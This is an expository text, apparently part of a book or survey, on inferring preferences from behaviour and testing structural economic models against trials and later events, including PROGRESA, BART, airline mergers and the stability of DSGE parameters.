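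To find out why the players fell short, Anderson and colleagues fitted three models of how far ahead a server plans: to the end of the serve, the point or the whole game. They also used each model to estimate the probabilities that would make the server's choices sensible. For instance, a server who often varies direction must think the directions are about equally good, unless the variation is noise.

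The whole-game model usually fitted the data only if servers were assumed to be far too pessimistic. It implied that Nadal had a 64% chance of winning a service game against Federer, when he actually won 79%. The model in which servers look ahead to the end of the point fitted best overall, though not for every pair of players. Under the beliefs estimated with that model, players could have gained almost nothing by planning further ahead. Anderson and colleagues conclude that players fell short mainly because they misjudged their own and their opponents' strengths and weaknesses, not because they couldn't optimise.

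An analyst who instead assumed that the players' beliefs were correct and inferred the reward from their choices would have concluded that they like the weaker serves for their own sake. The analyst would then have predicted that showing them the true odds would not change how they serve.

The study still relies on assumptions about the planner. The inferred beliefs depend on how far ahead the server looks, and the study compared only three models. The large gains would also shrink in real matches, because receivers would notice a predictable server and adapt. Earlier studies also conflict with the study's starting point. Walker and Wooders (2001) found equal success rates for serves to the left and right, and Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) confirmed this with nearly 500,000 serves. Anderson and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to their method, which treats the game as a whole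 instead of as a series of separate points.

### People who foresee how the estimate will be used

People may know more than the analyst assumes, including what the analysis is for. In *Equilibrium Counterfactuals*, Chemla and Hennessy (2021) argue that economists often violate the rational-expectations assumption in exactly the cases where their estimates matter. For example, an economist might estimate firms' costs by assuming that the firms expect today's tax to last, and the government might then use the estimate to change the tax. If the firms saw this coming, they were already responding to the future tax when the economist collected the data.

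A simplified version shows how the error arises. Let u be the quantity the economist wants to know, and let firms' behaviour be m = u + aγ, where γ is the tax change they expect. The economist assumes that γ = 0 and so reports the estimate û = m. The government then changes the tax by γ = bû. Firms that foresee all this behave according to m = u + abû, so

û = u / (1 − ab).

The estimate is two-thirds of the true value if ab is −0.5 and double the true value if ab is 0.5. If ab is 2, it has the wrong sign. The economist gets the right answer only when u is zero, the one case where the government has no reason to change the tax.

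Chemla and Hennessy use the American corporate tax cut of 2017 to show how large the error can be. Firms can deduct interest from taxable profits, so debt is less attractive when they expect a lower tax rate. In a calibrated example, an economist who ignores this expectation sees firms borrowing little, concludes that they must be afraid of bankruptcy, and overestimates bankruptcy costs by a factor of eight.

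Their remedy is to repeat the estimation. The economist starts with a provisional recommendation, estimates u assuming that firms expect it, and uses the estimate to work out a new recommendation. When the recommendation stops changing, the estimate is correct if some technical conditions hold. One condition is that firms' behaviour still varies with u after they have taken the tax change into account. If ab is −1, the effect of the expected tax change cancels the direct effect of u, and firms with different values of u all behave alike.

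Each firm in this argument is too small to affect the estimate, so it prepares for what it expects and isn't trying to deceive anyone. But the firms need to know a great deal, including how the government will respond to the economist's report.

The objection matters only when people who know a machine is learning from them expect the learned reward to change their future circumstances, and act differently now because of that expectation. Suppose a city announces that it will set next year's tolls using a reward learned from this year's traffic. Drivers needn't change which road they take on an ordinary morning, because taking the motorway today neither raises next year's toll noticeably nor commits them to paying it. But they may well change their decisions about where to live or whether to buy a car, and an algorithm that learns from those decisions will have Chemla and Hennessy's problem.

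When a machine learns from only one person, that person can also influence the estimate deliberately. For example, a viewer might enjoy a comedy tonight 1 unit more than a documentary, but expect that choosing the documentary will improve the service's later suggestions by 2 units. This viewer would pick the documentary 73% of the time. An algorithm that doesn't treat its own learning as part of the environment will infer that the viewer enjoys the documentary 1 unit more than the comedy. If the service then stops adapting to what the viewer watches, the viewer will pick the documentary only 27% of the time.

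## Economists' predictions checked against trials and later events

Since the 1970s economists have tested structural models by forecasting the effect of an intervention and then checking what happened. The forecasts have been fairly good for grants and bonuses, though less exact than the summaries suggest. They have been poor for airline mergers. Most of the successes involve a known payment, and an analyst can often predict the effect of a known payment without having found the right reward function.

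### How a holdout test works

In a holdout test, the analyst estimates people's preferences from data that leave out the intervention, predicts its effect, and compares the prediction with what people did. A randomized trial makes the comparison cleaner because both groups should have the same mix of tastes, including unmeasured ones. Todd and Wolpin (2023), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, argue that a bad forecast must then be due to the model, although sampling error could also cause one.

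Economists hold data back because they usually build models by trial and error, changing the formula until it fits. After enough attempts some version will fit, whether or not it describes how people choose. Schorfheide and Wolpin (2016) analysed this as a game in which a government rewards two modellers for how well their models fit a trial. If the modellers see all the data, they tune their models to it and overstate the fit. In a numerical example, the government did best by showing them data from only the treated group or only the control group, and testing their models on the other group.

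The analyst can't always reserve the treated group's data for testing the model. Suppose people feel ashamed of claiming a welfare benefit. Nobody in the control group can claim it, so the analyst can't estimate the shame from their behaviour. The analyst could instead estimate it from how many eligible people in the treated group don't claim, and then test the model by predicting the control group's behaviour.

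Economists have no agreed standard for how accurate a forecast must be. Todd and Wolpin say only that forecasts should be "sufficiently" accurate (their quotation marks).

The first such test they know of that used a randomized trial is a 1985 study by David Wise. The trial offered rent subsidies to some low-income families and not to others. Wise estimated a model of housing demand from the control group alone, used it to forecast the effect of the subsidy, and compared the forecast with the trial's result.

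Wise had already made a similar check with Steven Venti. Their *Moving and Housing Expenditure* (1982) used a housing trial in Phoenix and Pittsburgh in which some families received a payment if they spent at least a set amount on rent. In their model, a family moves if the gain from a more suitable home outweighs the cost of moving. Data from the control families implied that the average family would give up $60 a month to avoid a move. The model therefore predicted that each dollar of unconditional cash aid would raise spending on rent by only 2 to 7 cents.

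Venti and Wise's forecasts for the treated families were close to the trial's results. They attributed most of the remaining gap to the trial, because families who knew they wouldn't move were less likely to enrol and more likely to drop out. They suggested that the model might be more reliable than the trial, but admitted that they could judge this only because someone had run the trial. Their explanation is plausible, but a model's predictions are much easier to defend if the modeller can blame the trial for a miss. The economist Harvey Rosen, reviewing the same programme of housing trials, concluded that economists could have improved their estimates of how families respond to housing allowances without an experiment.

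### PROGRESA

In 1997 the Mexican government began PROGRESA, which paid poor rural families to keep their children in school, provided the children attended at least 85% of the time. The grants rose with each grade because older children could earn more by working. From seventh grade, they were higher for girls, who were more likely to leave after primary school. The table shows the monthly grants in pesos, when a dollar was worth roughly 10 pesos.

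| Grade | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70 | 70 |
| 4 | 80 | 80 |
| 5 | 105 | 105 |
| 6 | 135 | 135 |
| 7 | 210 | 200 |
| 8 | 235 | 210 |
| 9 | 255 | 225 |

The trial covered 506 villages. The government assigned 320 of them at random to start in 1998, and the other 186 served as controls for about two years. Payments, including a smaller amount for health and nutrition, came to about a quarter of the average family's income. After a year, school attendance in the treated villages was 5 to 15 percentage points higher, depending on age and sex.

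Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, tried to forecast this effect from data on families who had never received a grant. They used data on the control villages from 1997 and 1998, and on the treated villages from 1997, before payments began. The journal version is Wolpin and Todd (2006), *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*.

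School was free up to ninth grade, so there were no differences in fees from which to learn how families respond to price. Todd and Wolpin used children's wages instead, since a family that sends a child to school gives up what the child could have earned. In the simplest version of their argument, school is worth α + ε to the family, where ε is a normally distributed shock with standard deviation σ, and the child could earn w. The family chooses school if α + ε is at least w, so the probability of attendance is

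1 − F((w − α)/σ),

where F is the cumulative normal distribution. A grant of b for attending changes w to w − b. Someone who knows α and σ from families facing different wages can therefore predict the effect of a grant that nobody has yet received.

In the full model, a married couple decides each year whether to have another child and whether each child aged 6 to 15 goes to school, stays at home or, from age 12, works for pay. Parents care about consumption, how many children they have, their children's schooling and having children at home. There are three types of household with different tastes, and the analyst can't see which type a family is. To separate the effect of wages from that of tastes, Todd and Wolpin assume that a village's distance from a city affects what children can earn but not how much parents like having them at home.

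The table compares Todd and Wolpin's forecasts with the trial results for children aged 12 to 15. Almost all younger children attended school anyway. The predicted effects vary with the village group and year used to calculate them. The measured effects vary because Todd and Wolpin made three comparisons: treated villages with control villages, treated villages before and after treatment, and the change in treated villages with the change in control villages.

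| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance with the grant, predicted | 74.9% | 77.1% |
| Attendance with the grant, measured | 74.4% | 76.3% |
| Effect of the grant, predicted | 10.9 to 11.7 points | 10.7 to 12.1 points |
| Effect of the grant, measured | 7.9 to 11.5 points | 3.1 to 6.8 points |

The predicted attendance rates are within one percentage point of the measured ones. The model also predicts the grant's effect well for girls, but its predicted effect for boys is more than one and a half times the largest of the three measured effects. Its attendance rate for boys is still accurate because it overestimates the effect and underestimates attendance without the grant, and these errors nearly cancel. It implies that about 65% of the boys in treated villages would have attended without the grant, while 72.5% of boys in the control villages attended.

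The model's error for boys is weak evidence against it because the comparison includes only 262 treated boys and 182 controls. A rough calculation that ignores the clustering of children in villages gives a 95% interval of about −4 to 12 points for the raw difference, so the trial can't rule out either the model's prediction for boys or no effect. Todd and Wolpin also restricted their sample to families without land, and they note that the measured effects for boys in the full sample were larger and close to those for girls.

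The forecasts were worse for children aged 13 to 15 who had finished primary school but were behind for their age. The model predicted that 58.7% of these girls and 66.7% of these boys would attend school with the grant, but the measured rates were 51.5% and 58.3%. These samples are even smaller (66 girls and 96 boys), but the grant mattered most for these children because about half of them were out of school without it.

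### A forecast that needs no reward function

Todd and Wolpin (2006), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of Social Programs*, made a second forecast of PROGRESA's effects without estimating what families want. Suppose a family has 660 pesos a month apart from the child's earnings, the child could earn 550, and the grant for attending school would be 200. With the grant, the family has 860 pesos if the child studies and 1,210 if the child works. A family without a grant faces the same choice if it has 860 pesos apart from the child's earnings and the child could earn 350. The analyst can therefore predict how the first family will respond to the grant from what families like the second already do.

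The forecasts, in percentage points, used only children from the control villages.

| Age | Girls, predicted | Girls, measured | Boys, predicted | Boys, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 | 6.8 | 7.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 |
| 14–15 | 9.9 | 14.8 | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| 12–15 | 8.9 | 11.3 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

For girls, the method correctly predicted a larger effect at older ages. For boys, it predicted the average effect well only because its predictions were much too low for younger boys and much too high for older ones.

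Matching families in this way works only if both have the same options. If a child can also stay at home without working, the first family then has 660 pesos and the second has 860, so they no longer face the same choice. This matters in rural Mexico, where 44% of the 15-year-old girls in Todd and Wolpin's earlier sample were neither at school nor in paid work in 1997.

The method also can't predict far beyond the range of past data. If the grant in the example rose to 300 pesos, the matching family would need a child who could earn only 250, but the lowest village wage in the data was 330. About 11% of the children had no usable match with the actual grants, and this rose to 38% of the girls and more than half of the boys when the grants were 50% larger. A structural model can still produce a number for these children, but that number comes from the model's formula and not from comparable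 families in the data.

### Whether a peso of grant equals a peso of wages

Both forecasts assume that families treat a peso of grant like a peso of forgone wages. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2010), in *Education Choices in Mexico*, used the trial to test this assumption. They fitted a different model to data from both treated and control villages, so that the grant and the wage could have separate effects. Their model covers boys aged 10 to 16, treats each child's schooling as a separate decision and leaves out fertility. It also lets past schooling affect how hard it is to continue.

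The grant affected the value of going to school about four times as much as an equal change in wages did, and a statistical test clearly rejected the hypothesis that the two effects were equal. One possible reason is that PROGRESA paid mothers, while the child's wage may go to someone else. Another is that extra money may be worth more to a family when the child is studying than when the child is working.

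On average, the trial raised these boys' enrolment by 5.0 percentage points. The full model gives 4.7 points. Attanasio and colleagues also estimated a simpler version from the control villages alone, treating grants and wages alike, which gives 3.1. Only the second figure is a forecast, because the full model was estimated partly from the treated boys' data. The forecast is about one standard error (1.8 points) below the measured effect, so the average effect would not have been enough to reject the simpler model. The stronger evidence comes from how enrolment varied with the size of the grant, which differed by grade.

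Even the full model missed the trial's most striking feature, a 14-point effect at age 14, and predicted a smoother curve. Attanasio and colleagues also estimated that PROGRESA raised children's wages in the treated villages by about 6%, because fewer children were looking for work. A forecast that holds wages fixed leaves out this change in the environment.

If Attanasio and colleagues are right about the grant, Todd and Wolpin used the wrong exchange rate between wages and grants, and the accuracy of their predictions for girls was partly due to luck or to other parts of the model. The two studies are hard to compare directly because they used different samples. The measured effect for boys aged 12 to 15 was 6.6 points among the eligible families in Attanasio and colleagues' data and 3.8 points among Todd and Wolpin's landless families. The two control-based models also erred in opposite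 directions for boys.

### The redesign that the trial did not test

PROGRESA gave every eligible family the same schedule of grants, so the trial couldn't show what a different schedule would do. Almost all children attended grades 3 to 5 anyway, so the grants for those grades could do little to raise attendance. Todd and Wolpin used their 2003 model to simulate dropping those grants and raising the ones for grades 6 to 9 by 43%, which would cost about the same per family.

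| Average years of schooling by age 16 | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| No grants | 6.29 | 6.42 |
| Original grants | 6.83 | 6.96 |
| No grants before grade 6, higher grants after | 6.97 | 7.07 |

The redesign, which drops the early grants and raises the later ones, increases the programme's effect on schooling by about a quarter. Dropping the early grants alone would lose about 30% of the original gain, because families use the money for younger children to keep older ones in school. A matching exercise on single children would miss this effect.

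The model also predicted that paying 30,000 pesos for finishing ninth grade would lead more children to complete ninth grade but slightly fewer to complete sixth, apparently because parents would concentrate on the children most likely to earn the payment. It predicted that an unconditional payment of 5,000 pesos a year would have about a fifth of the original programme's effect on schooling at roughly nine times the cost.

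A good forecast of attendance one year ahead doesn't establish that these lifetime forecasts are right. The model implies that without grants about 20% of girls and 23% of boys finish ninth grade, but among eligible families, about 31% of people aged 16 to 20 in 1997 had finished it. An error this large in the baseline is a reason for caution about a redesign whose main benefit is in the later grades.

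Attanasio and colleagues simulated a similar change and found that it would almost double the effect on older boys without reducing younger boys' enrolment. They reported in 2010 that the Mexican government was piloting versions of the programme with similar changes. The agreement between the two models is somewhat reassuring, but both were fitted to data from the same villages, and those data didn't show how families responded to the higher grants.

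### Teachers, school grants and welfare

Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012) studied a trial in India that paid teachers for attendance. The organisers chose 60 of 120 rural schools at random. Teachers there received a standard monthly salary for 20 days' attendance, with 5% added for each extra day and 5% deducted for each day missed, up to ten days. A camera with a tamper-proof clock recorded them at the start and end of each day. Teachers were absent 21% of the time in these schools and 42% in the others.

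Duflo and her colleagues reversed the usual test, as Todd and Wolpin describe in their 2023 survey, by estimating a model from the teachers with the new contract and predicting what those without it would do. Under the new contract, the financial incentive to attend varied within each month, since a teacher who had already missed too many days lost nothing more by staying at home. If the camera itself had made teachers come to work, the model would have predicted too much attendance in the control schools. The forecasts were accurate, which suggested that most of the effect came from the pay. The model also predicted that its cheapest contract would achieve the same attendance for 22% less money, but nobody in the trial worked under that contract.

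For Mexico and Ecuador, Leite, Narayan and Skoufias (2015) used a much simpler model that treats each child's choice between school, work and both as a single decision with no planning ahead. Todd and Wolpin report that it reliably forecast the effects of PROGRESA and of Ecuador's cash grant. They write in the text that the estimation sample included both treated and control families, but their summary table lists only controls. The forecasts were a holdout test only if the model was estimated on controls alone. In that case, the result also shows that an accurate forecast of school attendance doesn't necessarily show how far ahead parents plan.

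A Canadian trial offered long-term welfare recipients a supplement to their earnings for up to three years if they found full-time work within twelve months. Lise, Seitz and Smith (2015) fitted a model of job search to the control groups in two provinces. It predicted very well how many people would move from welfare into work in British Columbia, but predicted too many in New Brunswick. When they refitted the model with the treated people included, its parameters changed in New Brunswick and stayed much the same in British Columbia. Refitting is a useful check because a parameter that changes under an intervention isn't structural with respect to that intervention.

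### Trains, retirement and airline mergers

Some forecasts concern events that affect everyone at once, so the analyst has no control group and must assume that nothing else important changed. Before San Francisco's BART trains opened in the 1970s, Daniel McFadden and colleagues estimated how commuters traded off time and money when choosing between cars and buses. They treated the train as a new combination of travel time, waiting time and cost. In his 2000 Nobel lecture, McFadden said they had forecast that BART would carry 6.3% of commuting trips, and that it actually carried 6.2%. The official forecast had been 15%.

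McFadden acknowledged that such accuracy was partly luck, given the margin of error. The forecast was still a harder test than most, because BART was a new action and simple logit models can badly misjudge how many customers a new option takes from similar ones. However, errors about which commuters would switch could cancel out in the overall share.

Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise (1992) studied a large firm whose pension plan strongly encouraged workers to stay until 55 and to leave before 65. In 1982 the firm offered a temporary bonus to workers over 55 who retired. The researchers estimated three models from earlier data and compared their forecasts with the departures that followed. The first was a probit, a reduced-form equation that relates a worker's chance of leaving to the worker's circumstances. The other two assumed that workers look ahead. In the *option value* model, a worker compares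 retiring now with the best single retirement date in the future. In the dynamic programming model, the worker also allows for changing plans as new information arrives.

As Todd and Wolpin noted in 2003, the dynamic model forecast the effect of the bonus better than the probit. The option value model did about as well as the dynamic one. The results therefore favour models in which workers look ahead, but they don't show whether workers follow the dynamic model's decision rule or the option value model's.

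Predictions for airline mergers were much less accurate. In a merger simulation, the economist estimates how passengers choose between flights and infers each airline's costs by assuming that it was already charging the most profitable fare. The economist then recalculates fares as if one owner set the prices of both merging airlines. Peters (2006) ran this calculation for five American mergers of the 1980s and compared the results with later fares. The simulation predicted that fares would rise by about 20% after Northwest merged with Republic, but they rose by 7%. It predicted a rise of about 6% for Continental and People Express, but fares rose by 29%. The other three forecasts were off by four to eight percentage points.

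Peters traced much of the error to the supply side, meaning the airlines' costs and how they competed. The results therefore don't show that the estimates of passengers' tastes were wrong, only that correct estimates would not have been enough for accurate predictions. A merger changes how rivals behave, and rivals are part of each firm's environment.

Later studies have had mixed results. Björnerstedt and Verboven (2016) examined a merger of Swedish painkiller producers, after which the merging firms raised their prices by about 40%. The study's simulation correctly predicted a large increase by those firms but underestimated how much some competitors would raise their prices.

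### The dispute over structural models

A test of simpler methods strengthened the case against structural models. LaLonde (1986) took a randomized trial of job training and replaced its control group with people from national surveys. Standard statistical corrections for the differences between the groups then produced widely varying estimates, many far from the trial's result. Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke argued in 2010 that economics had since undergone a "credibility revolution", as researchers turned to trials and to natural events that resemble them. This approach is often called *design-based* because its conclusions depend on how people came to receive the intervention and require few assumptions about how people make decisions.

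Angrist and Pischke used merger simulation as an example of what they opposed. They preferred studying how prices changed after past mergers to relying on a long chain of assumptions about consumers and firms. Aviv Nevo and Michael Whinston replied that regulators must often judge a merger unlike any earlier one, and that past mergers were not a random sample, since regulators blocked some and firms never proposed others. The dispute reflects Marschak's distinction between tried and untried interventions. The design-based answer is usually safer when a close precedent exists. Otherwise, regulators have to extrapolate, and a model at least makes explicit how they do so.

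The disagreement also covers how well a trial can predict the effects of a redesign. Andrews, Gentzkow and Shapiro suggested that readers could judge the PROGRESA redesign from the trial's separate results for younger and older children, since the redesign moves money from one group to the other. Todd and Wolpin answered that the redesign's effect depends on how older children respond to a larger grant, and the trial never varied the grant amount within a grade. A reader with only the trial results would have to assume, for instance, that a 43% larger grant has a 43% larger effect.

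In their 2023 survey, Todd and Wolpin propose combining the two approaches by first holding out one arm of a trial to test a model, then estimating it again from both arms to compare designs that the trial didn't include. This requires data on more than participation and outcomes. PROGRESA's surveys covered wages, income, schooling and distance to school for every household in the villages, which is why several groups could build models from them.

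The proposal is sensible, but researchers still have to choose between using data to test a model and using it to improve the model. Attanasio and colleagues discovered the difference between grants and wages because they used the treated villages in estimation, which left them no unused treated group on which to test the better model.

### How much a successful forecast proves

Nobody has a complete list of attempted holdout tests, so nobody can calculate a success rate. Journals and authors both have reasons to prefer a model that worked, but some failures are published. These include the predictions for New Brunswick and the airline mergers, and a standard model of food demand that got the direction of PROGRESA's effect wrong.

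A more specific problem is that modellers usually know the result before they predict it. By 2000, two years before the first draft of the structural study, Todd had co-written a paper estimating PROGRESA's effects on enrolment. Todd and Wolpin also chose parts of their formula by checking how well it fitted the estimation data, which is common practice. There is no sign that they adjusted it to match the trial, but readers can't verify this, as they could if the forecast had been published before the results. In the Indian study, the researchers used data from the control schools to help choose the model as well as to test it, so a good match is less surprising. The BART forecast is stronger in this respect because it predicted ridership before the railway opened.

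The tests also differ in how far they went beyond past experience. PROGRESA was a new programme, but most of its grants were equivalent to wage and income differences already present among Mexican families. BART was a new travel option, but its mix of time and cost was familiar. A merger puts two firms' prices under one owner, and the earlier data may contain nothing comparable. Some forecasts involve no new intervention. Keane and Wolpin (1997) used young men's early careers to predict their later occupations, and their structural model did better than a non-structural one for white-collar jobs and worse for blue-collar jobs. As Todd and Wolpin point out, this kind of test can't distinguish well between similar models, because careers follow such strong age trends.

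An accurate forecast supports a learned reward only if the forecast depended on getting the reward right. The PROGRESA grant, the Indian teachers' pay and the retirement bonus are all close to known payments, so by Kalouptsidi and colleagues' results, a reward distorted by potential shaping would have passed these tests as easily as the true one. The matching forecast estimated no reward at all and still predicted the effect on girls fairly well.

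The successful forecasts support other parts of the models. If a model were wrong about how people trade off money against schooling, or badly wrong about how consistently they choose, its forecast would usually be wrong too. Forecasts of the retirement bonus's effect also depended on whether workers look ahead. A policy copied from data that included no grants could not have made these forecasts.

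A change in the transition law would be a harder test of the reward itself. In the Mexican villages, children failed about 15% of their school years and had to repeat the grade. If the government improved teaching so that failures became rare, attending school would lead to the next grade more often, and the effect on attendance would depend on how much parents value each grade reached, as opposed to each year spent at school. Two rewards could give the same forecasts for every grant in the PROGRESA schedule but different forecasts for this reform. Before a trial, an analyst could check for such differences by computing bounds on the forecast. If the bounds coincide, the trial can still test the rest of the model, but it can't show which reward is right.

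## Evidence on whether preferences stay fixed when the regime changes

A forecast can be right because its errors cancel, as happened with boys' school attendance in PROGRESA. A more direct test of whether a parameter is structural is to estimate it before and after the regime changes and compare the two estimates. Economists have done this for family budgets and for whole economies, and found that many of the parameters changed. It is harder to establish why. People's preferences may have changed, the model may have left something out, or the decisions may have been made by a group in which the balance of power shifted.

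### Cash for mothers and the food budget

As families get richer, they usually spend a smaller share of their budget on food. Economists describe this with an *Engel curve*, which in its simplest form is

w = θ₀ + θ₁ log c,

where w is the share of spending that goes on food, c is total spending, and θ₁ is negative for a necessity. If a grant raises log c by some amount, the food share should change by θ₁ times that amount.

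Angelucci and Attanasio (2013), in *The Demand for Food of Poor Urban Mexican Households*, tested this prediction on Oportunidades, the later name for PROGRESA, after it expanded into towns. They had data on 9,945 eligible families from 2002, before any payments, and from 2004. In the areas that later received the programme, θ₁ was −0.055 in 2002, and the programme raised log spending by about 0.041. The food share should therefore have fallen by 0.2 percentage points, but it rose by about 2 points.

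That gap is only marginally significant. The result for meat, fish, eggs and dairy products is much clearer. The Engel curves predicted that these foods' share of the food budget would rise by 0.4 to 0.7 points, but it rose by about 4 points. When Angelucci and Attanasio refitted the curve for these foods with 2004 data, its slope had dropped from 0.094 to 0.037 in the programme areas but had hardly changed in the other areas, going from 0.073 to 0.082.

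The government started the urban programme in the poorest areas rather than in randomly chosen ones, so the measured effects depend on how well the researchers matched families across areas. They checked the matching on families too well off to qualify, for whom the effect should have been zero. The estimated effect was close to zero when they allowed for the growth of each state's economy, but more than 14% of spending when they didn't.

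Angelucci and Attanasio argue that the Engel curve went wrong because it treats the family as one person with one set of tastes, while the programme paid mothers and so gave them more say in the family's choices. Suppose a wife would spend 40% of the food money on high-protein food and her husband 25%, and the family's choice is a weighted average of the two. If her weight is one third, the family spends 30%. If the grant raises her weight to 0.6, the family spends 34%. Neither spouse's tastes have changed, but an analyst who models the family as one person will wrongly conclude that its taste for protein has increased.

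Mothers also had to attend classes on nutrition and health, so the programme may have changed what they wanted to buy. To separate this effect from a change in who decides, Angelucci and Attanasio looked at 746 households headed by a woman with no husband at home who earned at least 60% of the income. These women also attended the classes, but they already made the decisions. For them, the Engel curves predicted a rise of 1.3 to 4.2 points in the high-protein share, and the measured rise was 2.4 to 3.5. They conclude that the curves held in these households, which favours the explanation that paying women changed who decides.

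This evidence is weak. The measured rise has a standard error of 2.5 points, so the data are consistent with no rise and with a rise twice as large as in the full sample. The measured rise was also only slightly smaller than in the full sample, even though these homes had no balance of power to shift.

The randomised rural programme provides a better test. There, the payments raised total spending, but food's share of it stayed roughly constant instead of falling. Attanasio and Lechene (2013), in *Efficient responses to targeted cash transfers*, explain this with a *collective model*, in which a couple maximises

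μ v_A + (1 − μ) v_B.

Here v_A and v_B are the two spouses' own utilities, and μ is the weight on the first spouse. The weight can depend on anything that gives one spouse more say. The two factors Attanasio and Lechene used were whether the village received the programme and how large and wealthy the wife's network of relatives was compared with the husband's.

Both factors work only through μ, so if the programme affects the share spent on meat twice as much as a larger family network does, with total spending held constant, it must also affect the share spent on every other food twice as much. The data did not reject this prediction, and there is no particular reason to expect nutrition classes to produce the same pattern. The model also reproduced the programme's effects on what families ate. This was not a holdout test, however, because the programme was one of the two factors, and estimating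 its effect on μ required data from the treated villages.

### What macroeconomic models hold fixed

Many central banks use *dynamic stochastic general equilibrium* (DSGE) models, which describe a whole economy of households and firms that plan ahead and face random shocks. The modeller treats some parameters as fixed, such as how patient households are, how readily they trade leisure for pay, and how much capital contributes to production. To evaluate a new rule for setting interest rates, the modeller keeps these parameters, changes the rule, and recomputes everyone's plans.

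Most of these models also fix how often firms reconsider their prices. They usually make an assumption named after the economist Guillermo Calvo, that every firm has the same chance of reconsidering each quarter. If the chance of *not* reconsidering is 0.75, a firm goes 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 quarters between decisions on average. There is good reason to doubt that this probability is structural. It describes neither tastes nor technology, and an outdated price costs a firm more when inflation is high, which gives the firm an incentive to reconsider sooner.

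Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, illustrates how useful fixed parameters would be. Neural networks trained on a simulated economy under one government rule often predicted badly under another. Training the same networks on data that the DSGE models generated under a range of rules reduced the errors by a factor of 10 to 280 when a new rule pushed the economy into unfamiliar states. But the simulated economies are built to keep the same preferences under every rule, so the experiment can't show whether preferences stay fixed in real economies.

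### Has the Lucas critique mattered in practice?

For two decades after Lucas's critique, economists cited it far more often than they tested it. In 1995, Ericsson and Irons surveyed the papers that cited it. According to *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?* (Estrella and Fuhrer, 1999), the survey showed how hard it was to find a careful formal test of whether the problem mattered in practice. Because so few people had looked for evidence, its absence meant little, and the critique's practical importance remained an open question.

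Estrella and Fuhrer treated the critique as an empirical hypothesis that could be wrong in two ways. An equation that ignores expectations could stay accurate after a regime change if the change was small, or if people kept forecasting with the same rule of thumb. A model built from preferences could fail if it described the preferences or the expectations wrongly.

They compared two kinds of equation for inflation and output, using American data from 1966 to 1997. The backward-looking equations contained only past values, while the forward-looking ones came from theories of optimising households and firms. The backward-looking equations accounted for 81% of the variation in inflation and 90% of the variation in output relative to its potential. The forward-looking ones accounted for essentially none. (This measure is somewhat unfair to the forward-looking equations because of how Estrella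 and Fuhrer had to estimate them, but the difference is very large.)

They then looked for breaks when the Federal Reserve changed its procedures or its chairman, in 1979, 1982 and 1987. Some forward-looking models were less stable than the backward-looking ones, and the journal version, *Monetary Policy Shifts and the Stability of Monetary Policy Models* (2003), keeps this conclusion. On this evidence, deriving an equation from preferences doesn't make it structural.

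Backward-looking equations may still fail when policy changes, because stability tests can miss real breaks. The Federal Reserve changed course in October 1979, yet only one of Estrella and Fuhrer's two tests found a sign of a break in its interest-rate rule at that date. Tests that can miss a change this well documented could easily miss its effects on households and firms. Lubik and Surico (2010), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, showed that a change in the central bank's rule can alter the size of the random errors as well as the coefficients, and that standard stability tests often miss the break when this happens. After allowing for changing errors, they found that the Lucas critique did matter in the American data.

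Like Haavelmo, Estrella and Fuhrer also warn that a stable record doesn't guarantee stability under a new kind of change.

### Price-setting parameters that follow inflation

*How Structural Are Structural Parameters?* (Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez, 2008) tests whether the parameters of a DSGE model drift over time, using 184 quarters of American data. The households and firms in the model know that the drifting parameter can change. The central bank's response to inflation became much stronger around 1980, as other researchers had found. The price-setting parameter also changed, with firms reconsidering their prices more often as inflation rose in the 1960s and 1970s and less often as it fell.

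This is what one would expect if firms decide when a new price is worth the trouble. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez therefore interpret the drift mainly as a sign that the Calvo assumption is wrong. They add that the parameter may also reflect factors missing from the model, such as energy prices.

Cogley (2008), in *Comment on "How Structural Are Structural Parameters?"*, objected that the original paper let only one parameter drift at a time. If the central bank's rule changed in 1980 and the model holds that rule constant, some other parameter has to move to fit the data. An analyst could then attribute to firms a change that the central bank made. More generally, when a model is wrong, re-estimating it after a regime change adjusts every parameter to give the best fit, including the preference parameters.

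Cogley and Argia Sbordone had allowed the long-run trend in inflation to drift instead. One fixed set of price-setting parameters then fitted inflation well from the 1960s to the 2000s, and letting the parameters vary did not clearly improve the fit. Their estimate implied that a typical price lasts 4.1 months, close to the 4.4 months other researchers had found in records of individual prices.

In another *Comment on "How Structural Are Structural Parameters?"*, Schorfheide (2008) estimated a similar model separately for three periods. The method combines the data with a starting guess, and the table shows both the guess and the estimates.

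| Parameter | Starting guess | 1955–69 | 1970–79 | 1987–2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly chance that a firm does not reconsider its price | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Strength of consumption habits | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Responsiveness of working hours to pay | 1.99 | 1.02 | 1.23 | 1.39 |

The price-setting parameter fell in the high-inflation 1970s and then returned almost exactly to its old value. The two preference parameters look more stable, but the evidence for this is weaker than it seems. The estimates of habit strength hardly differ from the starting guess, so the data may have added little information about it. The estimates of how hours worked respond to pay have very wide margins of error.

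Schorfheide also used each set of estimates to predict the effects of an interest-rate cut. The trade-off between inflation and output was similar in all three periods, within the margin of error. This resembles the earlier result that different rewards can lead to the same prediction. A change in a parameter is a reason to check a forecast, but the forecast may still be sound.

### Preferences that move only in the estimates

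Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez give a simple example of how a model can make preferences appear to change when they haven't. They simulate an economy in which people live for two periods, saving when young and spending their savings when old. Everyone's discount factor is always 0.96. If an economist fits a standard model with one household that lives forever, the estimated discount factor is above 1, as if people preferred later rewards to earlier ones, and it changes whenever the population's growth rate does.

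Treating a varied population as one household can have the same effect. Suppose each of 100 people works full time if daily take-home pay reaches a personal minimum. Five people have a minimum between 90 and 100 pesos, and 20 have one between 80 and 90. If a tax lowers take-home pay from 100 to 90, five people stop working. If another tax of the same size lowers it to 80, 20 more stop. An economist who models one average worker will conclude that this worker has become far more sensitive to pay.

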